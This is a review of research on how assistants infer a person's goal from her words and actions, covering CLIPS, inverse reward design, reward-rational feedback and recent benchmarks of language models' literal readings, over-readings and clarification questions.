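*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that interprets requests and actions together, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). It plays a kind of assistance game, in which only the human principal knows the goal. In the main test, the principal and a robot move around a grid, and the principal wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors often block the way, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. The robot can fetch keys and unlock doors.

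CLIPS assumes that the principal does the following:

1. She picks a goal and plans for both herself and the robot, with noisy rationality.
2. From time to time she decides to speak. She looks a few steps ahead in the plan, finds the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and picks a few of them at random.
3. She puts these steps into ordinary words.
4. She carries out her own part of the plan and expects the robot to do the rest.

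A language model supplies the probabilities for the third step but doesn't decide what the robot should do. It receives a few examples that pair a formal command with a sentence such as "Hand me the blue key", and then estimates how likely the principal's words would be for any other command.

For each possible goal, the robot multiplies its current belief by the probability of the principal's latest action. If she has spoken, it also multiplies by the probability of her words, which it calculates by summing over all the commands that could have produced them. In one problem, she asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. The robot picks up the one that would help her reach the yellow gem, because her movements and words together fit that plan best.

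The robot then estimates how much effort each of its possible actions would require from the pair under each goal, and takes the action with the lowest average, weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is. It can therefore help before it knows the goal. In another problem, the principal asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. Suppose that the other door would save two steps if she wanted the likelier gem, but waste ten if she didn't. If the robot were 60% sure that she wanted the likelier gem, choosing the door to both gems would waste 1.2 steps on average, and choosing the other would waste 4.

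### Why the robot ignores its own behaviour

The principal's plan includes the robot's actions as well as her own, so the robot could try to learn her goal from both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against this, because a robot that hasn't moved yet could conclude that she must want something that doesn't require its help.

Suppose the principal is equally likely at first to want either of two gems. On any given turn, her plan has the robot start moving with probability 0.9 if she wants the first gem, and stay still with probability 0.9 if she wants the second. The robot waits for three turns because it isn't sure what to do. If it counted its own waiting as evidence, each turn would favour the second gem by nine to one. After three turns it would be 99.9% sure that she wanted the second gem and so didn't need help, although nothing she had done supported this.

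CLIPS counts only the probability of the principal's actions, not the robot's, because the robot chose its own actions and they did not come from her plan. It can still learn from how she responds. If she walks up to a locked door and stops, that is evidence that she expected somebody to open it.

An outsider watching two people carry out a shared plan should take both people's actions into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier models of cooperation used this outsider's formula for the partners themselves. This is another way a method suited to a keyhole observer can mislead a participant.

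### One key requested, two needed

In one problem, the principal asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. A robot that follows her request literally fetches one, while CLIPS fetches both.

Here the robot must not read too much into what the principal left out. Suppose that the plan for the red gem has the robot fetch two red keys, the plan for another gem has it fetch one, and both gems are equally likely to be her goal. If she always mentioned everything she needed, a request for one key would rule out the red gem. But in CLIPS, a request need only summarize the plan. If she is equally likely to mention the first key, the second or both, she will ask for a single key two times out of three when she wants the red gem. Her request then lowers the probability of the red gem only from 50% to 40%. If her steps so far are also four times as likely for someone heading to the red gem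 as for someone heading to the other, the probability rises to 73%.

The robot also loses little by fetching the second key in case the principal needs it, because picking up a key in this test carries a penalty of 1 for the robot and 5 for the principal.

In the example with the shapes, the omission of "circle" was good evidence because the word would have been just as easy to say. But listing everything the robot should do takes more effort than making a short request, and the principal can expect the robot to see from the map that the gem is behind two doors. The railway clerk who volunteers a gate number is likewise completing the passenger's plan.

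Completing a request is different from correcting it. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which children who heard someone ask for the wrong tool handed over the one they thought the person needed. CLIPS allows for some imperfect planning, but it has no separate model of what the principal believes. If she asked for a blue key because she had mistaken a red door for a blue one, CLIPS would look for a goal that a blue key would help with.

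### How well it worked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems involving gems. They compared it with two versions of CLIPS, one that used only the principal's request and one that used only her actions, and with a literal follower, which carried out the request in whatever way took the robot the least effort. They also tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can interpret images, and 100 people, each of whom judged 15 of the problems.

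| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Length of plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Request only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal follower | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

Precision is the share of the method's chosen forms of help that were among the best, and recall is the share of the best forms that it chose. Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. No method could reach 1, because in some problems the evidence fitted several gems equally well.

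The version that used only the request had the same words as the literal follower, but its precision was 0.90 instead of 0.65. Most of the improvement in helpfulness therefore came from treating the words as part of a plan. Watching the principal as well added a smaller improvement, though it helped a lot in identifying the gem.

The results were different in a second set of 25 problems, in which the robot helped to lay a table, prepare food or serve drinks. CLIPS had a precision of 0.87, but the request-only version had 0.59, slightly below the literal follower's 0.64. The request-only version had much higher recall than the literal follower, at 0.96 against 0.70, so it found nearly everything the principal needed but also chose things she didn't. When someone has put three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", the robot can tell how many to bring only from the plates.

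These comparisons depend on problems that the researchers designed, many of them so that the request alone would be ambiguous. The researchers also wrote the requests, and a program played the principal when they measured the length of the plans. CLIPS had a list of every possible goal, either four gems or at most 12 household tasks, and checked them all, which becomes impractical when there are many more goals. GPT-4V saw a single picture of each problem, and its score is weak evidence about newer language models. Researchers have since tested those models on other kinds of requests.

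CLIPS also can't ask which key the principal means. Its method for choosing actions ignores the benefit of learning more before acting, so it would count a question only as a delay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over what the robot might learn as well as what it might do, which would let it ask questions when the answers were worth the delay.

### A reward function as a message

A principal can also tell a robot what she wants by writing a reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should treat this function as evidence of what she wants rather than the definition of it. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt and doesn't think of lava. If her reward function has no penalty for lava, a robot that follows the function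 literally will drive straight into any lava in its way.

Their robot assumes that designers choose reward functions that work well where they tested them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The training maps had no lava, so a function that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot therefore learns a lot from it about grass and nothing about lava.

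Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with interpreting language. The designer is like the speaker, and a robot that simply maximises the written reward is like the literal listener. Like the exaggerated message about circles, the reward function suits the choices its designer had in mind but can be badly wrong for others.

A robot that knows it is uncertain still needs a way to decide what to do. If it maximises average reward, it will still drive through lava that it thinks is equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount, because the average is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot consider a sample of plausible reward functions and plan for the worst one. This keeps the robot out of the lava, but would also keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

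Computing these beliefs exactly is difficult, because the robot would have to work out the behaviour that every possible reward function would have produced. One of their shortcuts turns the written reward into a demonstration. The robot works out how that reward would have made it behave in training, pretends the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

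In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than a literal one did. It also did better when two sensors that had agreed throughout training disagreed over lava, because it headed for a target that both sensors recognised. Both robots did worse when they had to rely on a program that classified all terrain as grass, dirt or target, and so could mistake lava for a target. No real designers took part. The method also assumes that the robot knows where the designer tested it and that her mistakes are random, though people's oversights may be more systematic.

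*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has a designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then treats each function as evidence about a single underlying aim. This was easier for designers than writing one function that worked everywhere, and it led to better performance.

### Why she pressed the off switch

How a principal gives feedback can be as informative as the feedback itself. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every kind of feedback as a noisily rational choice among options. To interpret the feedback, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option would have led to. For instance, someone who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

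Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to the choice between kinds of feedback. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug on its way to a goal worth 3 points. Its owner can let it continue, nudge it so that it only grazes the rug, or switch it off so that it neither touches the rug nor reaches the goal. Crossing an ordinary rug loses 2 points and grazing it loses 1. For a precious rug, the losses are 12 and 6. The robot assigns equal probability to both kinds of rug, and the temperature is one.

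Suppose she switches the robot off. If the robot considers only that she could have let it continue, it will be 79% sure that the rug is precious. If it also considers that she could have nudged it, it will be 91% sure, because a nudge would have been the better choice for an ordinary rug.

This owner chooses feedback for its effect on the robot's immediate behaviour, not for what the robot will learn, so the robot is a literal observer. If she had switched it off over an ordinary rug to teach it about rugs in general, it would overestimate that rug's value. Jeon and colleagues' formula does not distinguish between information that people mean to give and information they leak. A robot can infer from a neat row of shoes by the door that somebody cares about tidiness, whether or not anyone meant it to know. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this approach for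 six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

### Objects arranged for someone to understand

Unlike the owner of the shoes, a host who leaves a key beside an open guest book is arranging them for someone else to interpret. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) study cases like this in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*. The user is the principal and the designer is the assistant, which reverses the usual roles. Both know what the user wants, but only the designer knows how the object works.

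In their game, 60 people acted as designers, placing identical-looking keys on trays in a small maze to help a user work out which door each key opened. A literal designer would choose the tray that made the user's route shortest. A pragmatic designer would also consider what the user would conclude from the key's position, and might accept a slightly longer route to make it clearer which door the key opened. The pragmatic model's predictions correlated with people's placements at 0.954, compared with 0.316 for the literal model.

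Another 50 people then saw the most popular arrangements and rated which door each key opened. In one arrangement, the key was on a central tray equally far from both doors, so distance alone gave no reason to prefer either. People still favoured door 2, presumably because a helpful designer would have used one of the trays on the left if the key opened door 1. The absence of a key on the left is evidence in the same way as the word "circle".

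The evidence that users reason like this is weaker than the evidence about designers. The correlation with users' ratings was 0.949 for the pragmatic model and 0.906 for the literal one, and the margins of error overlap. People usually put a key near its door, so distance alone is a good guide. Ying and colleagues also fitted all their models to these same responses, so a test with new mazes would be more convincing.

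### Showing and telling when people see different things

A request for "the red key" works only if both people can see which keys are red. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested how well words and demonstrations work when teacher and learner see different things. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw only the objects' colours and shapes, and had to discover how these indicated their values. After each of ten rounds, a teacher who could see the values either sent chat messages or played the round again while the learner watched. Half the teachers could also see the colours and shapes.

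The table gives the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

| | Teacher could see colours and shapes | Teacher could see only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so the messages were no use when the teacher couldn't see what the learner saw. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round, when the objects were in new places. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see what the learner saw, because the learner watched them on a screen that showed the colours and shapes.

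When both could see the colours and shapes, words were more precise than demonstrations. Only learners who had received messages gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Those who had watched demonstrations learned more reliably that circles in general were good, but not how much better some were than others. A teacher who picks up a pink circle might be choosing it for its colour, its shape or both.

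The demonstrators could have made this clearer by picking up a single object to reveal its value, since their own scores didn't count. Most played as well as they could, and when they didn't, Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy. They were mainly doing the task while someone watched, unlike the people who showed which coloured tiles were safe. The learners also couldn't write back. A reply such as "I see pink circles and yellow squares" might have made the chat much more useful.

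Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then using words to correct the details. A principal who speaks while she works provides both at once. If her robot's camera confuses red with orange, the robot may misunderstand which key she asked for, but it can still see which door she is walking towards.

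## How current language models read requests

People mostly type their requests to AI assistants, so the assistant can't watch what they do. It has only the words, the conversation so far and what it learned in training about how people talk. It can miss a hint or read one into an ordinary remark. Researchers have found that current language models make both mistakes, and which is more common depends heavily on the test.

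### Two speakers who leave things out

Models read too much into instructions in the block-building game from *When Contextual Inference Fails*. Three models from 2025 followed instructions from two invented speakers, who sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. The natural guess is that a missing detail matches what the builder has just made, so "stack two blocks" after a red tower means two red blocks. This guess was always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Literal Lisa. After building each structure, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 4 and then saw what the speaker had wanted.

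| Model | Filled the gap from context, Pia | Filled the gap from context, Lisa | Drop in confidence with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 92% | 0.1 |

Judging by its choices, Claude learned nothing about Lisa, but matching the context was probably still the best single guess. The colour that fitted the context was right one time in three. The instructions use at least five colours, so if Lisa's other intended colours were spread evenly over the remaining four, each would be right one time in six. GPT and Gemini therefore probably gained nothing by guessing differently. A builder who understood Lisa would mostly make the same guess as Claude, but with less confidence.

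Confidence is therefore a better sign of whether a model adapted to the speaker. GPT's confidence fell with Lisa and recovered quickly when Pia took over. Gemini adapted less, and its confidence stayed low when it moved from Lisa to Pia. Claude hardly distinguished between them. All three remained confident about complete instructions from either speaker. People who had done the same task showed a larger difference in confidence between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions than any model did. Some people kept filling gaps from context, while others started guessing at random.

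Afterwards, the models described Pia as easier to follow and Lisa as leaving out more, although both speakers left out details equally often. An assistant that concludes Lisa leaves out more will wait for her to give fuller instructions, but it needs to learn that her omissions mean something different from Pia's.

### Hints that models miss

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, found mostly the opposite mistake, in which models take words at face value. They gave eight models 943 multiple-choice questions in English and as many in Mandarin Chinese, covering indirect requests, irony, jokes and other kinds of implied meaning. They classified the wrong answers for six of the eight kinds of question, and this mistake was the most common in 31 of 32 sets of results. In scenarios written for testing, it accounted for 79% of errors in English and 66% in Chinese.

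Models averaged 87% in English and 81% in Chinese on indirect requests, which were among the easier questions in these scenarios. They did much worse on dialogue adapted from television comedies, which ten native speakers of each language also read.

| | Jokes, English | Irony, English | Implied meaning, English | Jokes, Chinese | Irony, Chinese | Implied meaning, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
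| Native speakers | 66% | 85% | 79% | 67% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78% | 95% | 87% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Average of eight models | 42% | 54% | 53% | 42% | 52% | 49% |

The strongest model beat the native speakers on every measure but one, so not all current models have this weakness. Several of the others were small, with as few as three billion parameters. Cao and colleagues also turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning.

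Models' errors on the television dialogue were literal interpretations more often than people's errors were, but the answer options explain part of this. The irony questions, for instance, offered no incorrect non-literal interpretation. The questions about implied meaning did offer one, and models working in Chinese chose it slightly more often than the literal option (41% of errors against 36%).

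A model can also represent what someone wants without acting on it. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. In half, the person is proud and wants the work acknowledged, and in the other half they want blunt criticism. All the messages end with the same words. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds apart. It classified every message correctly in all six models tested, even with phrasings that weren't in its training data. A classifier based only on which words appeared did no better than chance.

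Three of the models nevertheless offered unwanted feedback in 35% to 43% of their replies to people who wanted acknowledgement, while the other three did so in 7% to 18%. Kwon then steered the three worse models by altering their internal activity along a direction related to the intent, which reduced unwanted feedback to between 2% and 15%. This is evidence that the models had usable information about the intent, though strong steering could also make a model ignore an explicit request for criticism. All six models were open and had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently.

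Kwon describes this failure as answering the surface of a message and missing its intent. But the proud builder never asked for feedback, so we could equally say the models inferred a request nobody made. Or they may just have a habit of offering feedback.

### Hints that nobody gave

In other tests, models drew conclusions that were too strong. In *DRInQ* (2026), a test of what people imply in conversation, people averaged 89% and most leading models scored around 60%. Models repeatedly attributed hostile motives to a speaker because of a single negative detail, or treated a possible interpretation as an established one. In one example, a parent looks sheepish while repeating a request. The model took this as regret about an earlier decision, whereas people saw only embarrassment at having to ask again.

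Over-reading was also the more common mistake when nobody was addressing the model. *Mind the Motions* (2025) tested whether models could explain everyday body language, some of which had no particular psychological meaning. Models gave meaningless movements a meaning far more often than they dismissed meaningful ones. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) reports a similar problem with a system that infers people's motives from how they use their computers, and one participant called its conclusions "dramatized".

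These are keyhole cases, whereas the literal errors in PILAPS mostly occurred when a speaker did mean to convey something. The studies used different models and tasks, so they can't establish that the same models show both patterns. A model that did would infer suspect motives from behaviour that wasn't meant to communicate anything, and would also miss hints.

### Why the results disagree

A test can detect a mistake only if it includes cases where a model could make it. Suppose a model treats every remark about the cold as a request to close the window. It will score 100% on a test in which every such remark is a request, but only 20% in a house where one in five is. Non-literal interpretations are correct for the irony and indirect-request questions in PILAPS but usually wrong for Lisa's instructions in the block game. Neither error rate shows how often an assistant would misread ordinary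 requests, because that depends on how often people hint.

Some sentences can reasonably be read either literally or as implying something more. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all of them do. Most listeners would say yes, although the sentence is strictly true even if all the boys play. The researchers varied how much reasoning each model wrote out before answering. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. The share of non-literal readings of "some" fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and by 21 points in GPT-5, while DeepSeek-V4 became less literal.

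Longer reasoning seems to make many models treat these sentences as logic puzzles. When Kou and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and asked for an answer, models tended to favour the everyday meaning early on and abandon it later. But longer reasoning helped with replies that make sense only in context, such as answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" to mean no. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points.

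The prompt also affects which errors models make. When Cao and colleagues told models to reason step by step, literal answers became a slightly larger share of the models' errors. Telling the models to consider the speaker's mental state reduced that share, though in the specially written scenarios many of the remaining errors were other wrong interpretations.

### When the speaker knows something the listener doesn't

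In most of these tests, one fixed interpretation counts as correct. A listener following instructions can also make mistakes because the speaker described something badly. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had three models direct a fourth as it built a simulated Lego structure. Each director saw a different side of the finished structure, and only the builder could move blocks.

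A single model that saw all three sides and had a list of legal moves towards the goal raised the completed share of the structure by about 63 percentage points in 20 turns. The directors and builder raised it by only 10 to 16 points when they all saw every side but had to communicate, and by 6 to 8 when the information was divided between them. Much of the difficulty therefore came from giving and following instructions.

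VanderHoeven and colleagues told some builders to take each instruction at face value, and others to consider how informative, relevant and clear it was. When the directors were GPT-4.1-mini, the second prompt raised progress from 5.8 points to 8.7 (p ≈ 0.05). When they were GPT-5.4-mini, it made no significant difference, perhaps because their instructions needed less interpretation. The builders in these comparisons also had a tool that estimated how much each instruction would help; without it, there was no evidence that the second prompt helped with either set of directors.

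Inaccurate descriptions were the most damaging fault in the instructions, followed by irrelevant instructions and then excessive length. Giving two instructions at once had almost no effect. Directors sometimes kept giving instructions after their own side was finished, and builders who followed these failed more often. A pragmatic listener is vulnerable to this because it assumes the speaker has a good reason for speaking. The speakers and listeners were all models, so the experiment can't show how well either would work with people.

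### Training models to look for the implied meaning

If literal reading is partly a habit, training might change it. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, had models write 6,000 short questions about implied meaning and discard the half they judged worst. The models then practised comparing what a speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else, as a pragmatic listener does in the Rational Speech Acts model.

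Average accuracy on three existing tests rose by 5.4 points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.5 points for one with 14 billion. The larger model came within one point of the estimated human score on all three. Similar training without the explicit comparison also raised accuracy, but by less.

On one of the tests, the training cut literal errors from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22. Unsupported inferences, in which the model read too much into weak clues, did not decrease, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The published results don't show that training made them more frequent, however.

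But the training was unlikely to discourage over-reading, because Park and colleagues had the models discard any question they could answer without looking for an implied meaning. This gave the models little practice at recognising when a speaker meant only what they said. The tests didn't include a speaker like Lisa either, so they would have missed much of any increase in over-reading.

Park and colleagues suggest that models also need to check whether the context supports the alternatives they generate. Similarly, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, found that language models were good at proposing other things a speaker might have said or meant, but less reliable at judging those alternatives by formal measures than by intuition.

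### What developers tell their models

Developers want their models to avoid reading requests too literally or too freely. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent and context". In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". Users also seem to want models to infer some of what they leave unsaid. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people preferred models' replies when the models had been prompted to consider what a message implied.

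Guidance like this can't specify the right reading for every user. Pia would want an assistant to fill in the missing colour, while Lisa would want it to check with her first. An assistant that can't tell which kind of user it is helping can ask.

### When a question beats a guess

The block game also tested whether models ask questions when they should. In this version, a correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could ask one question per instruction, which lost it 5 points but always got a correct answer. A model that asked and then built accurately therefore gained 5 points overall. If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns 20p − 10 points on average, so guessing is better only when p is above 75%.

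A model with information about both speakers should therefore fill in Pia's missing details and ask about all of Lisa's. Over the 24 incomplete instructions, this would earn 180 points, compared with 120 for always asking and 80 for always guessing from context.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy on all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% |
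| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% |

None of the models came close to the best strategy. GPT had shown the largest drop in confidence with Lisa, but it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail, regardless of which speaker had left it out. People distinguished between the speakers even though nobody answered their questions. The half who asked at least one question did so in 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's.

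In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They collected 176 cases in which a junior researcher added information to a question after seeing the agent's first answer. The original question omitted limits such as a time or place in 45% of cases, precise technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

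Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions and gave them to three agents. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often carried on without asking. In their searches, they relied less on the user's words and more on what they had learned in training. Their reports met users' needs less well, but there was no evidence that the citations became less accurate. A user could therefore get a well-sourced report on the wrong question. Asking at the start might not always prevent this, because some people may work out what they want only after reading a first answer.

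Other studies also find that models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises a test in which ten language models did this, and did it more as conversations went on. It also describes a test in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. But some models ask too many questions. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and used an automated judge to assess the models' questions. Among trials that included questions, the judge found too much questioning in 38% of those with GPT-5.2 and too little in 31% of those with Gemini models.

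Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask for clarification either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They therefore trained models with two rewards. One teaches the model what to ask, and depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The other teaches it when to ask, by favouring questions about ambiguous requests and penalising questions about clear ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly trains an agent to ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it complete the task.

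An assistant that understands the goal may still need other information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined which missing details mattered most in 700 incomplete software tasks. Information about the error was most strongly associated with success, followed by details of the implementation and the computer's setup. These concrete details contributed more than abstract statements of the goal.

Much of this research has a language model play the user, which can make asking questions look better or worse than it would be with people. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models tried to work out a person's hidden goals in planning tasks. Answers from a simulated user greatly improved their performance in some cases. But the simulated user sometimes repeated the question back, and more often added false information to an otherwise correct reply. Unreliable answers make asking less useful.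 If only 80% of answers in the block game had been correct, and the builder had followed all of them, asking would have earned an average of 1 point instead of 5. The builder should then have asked only when its own guess had less than a 55% chance of being right.
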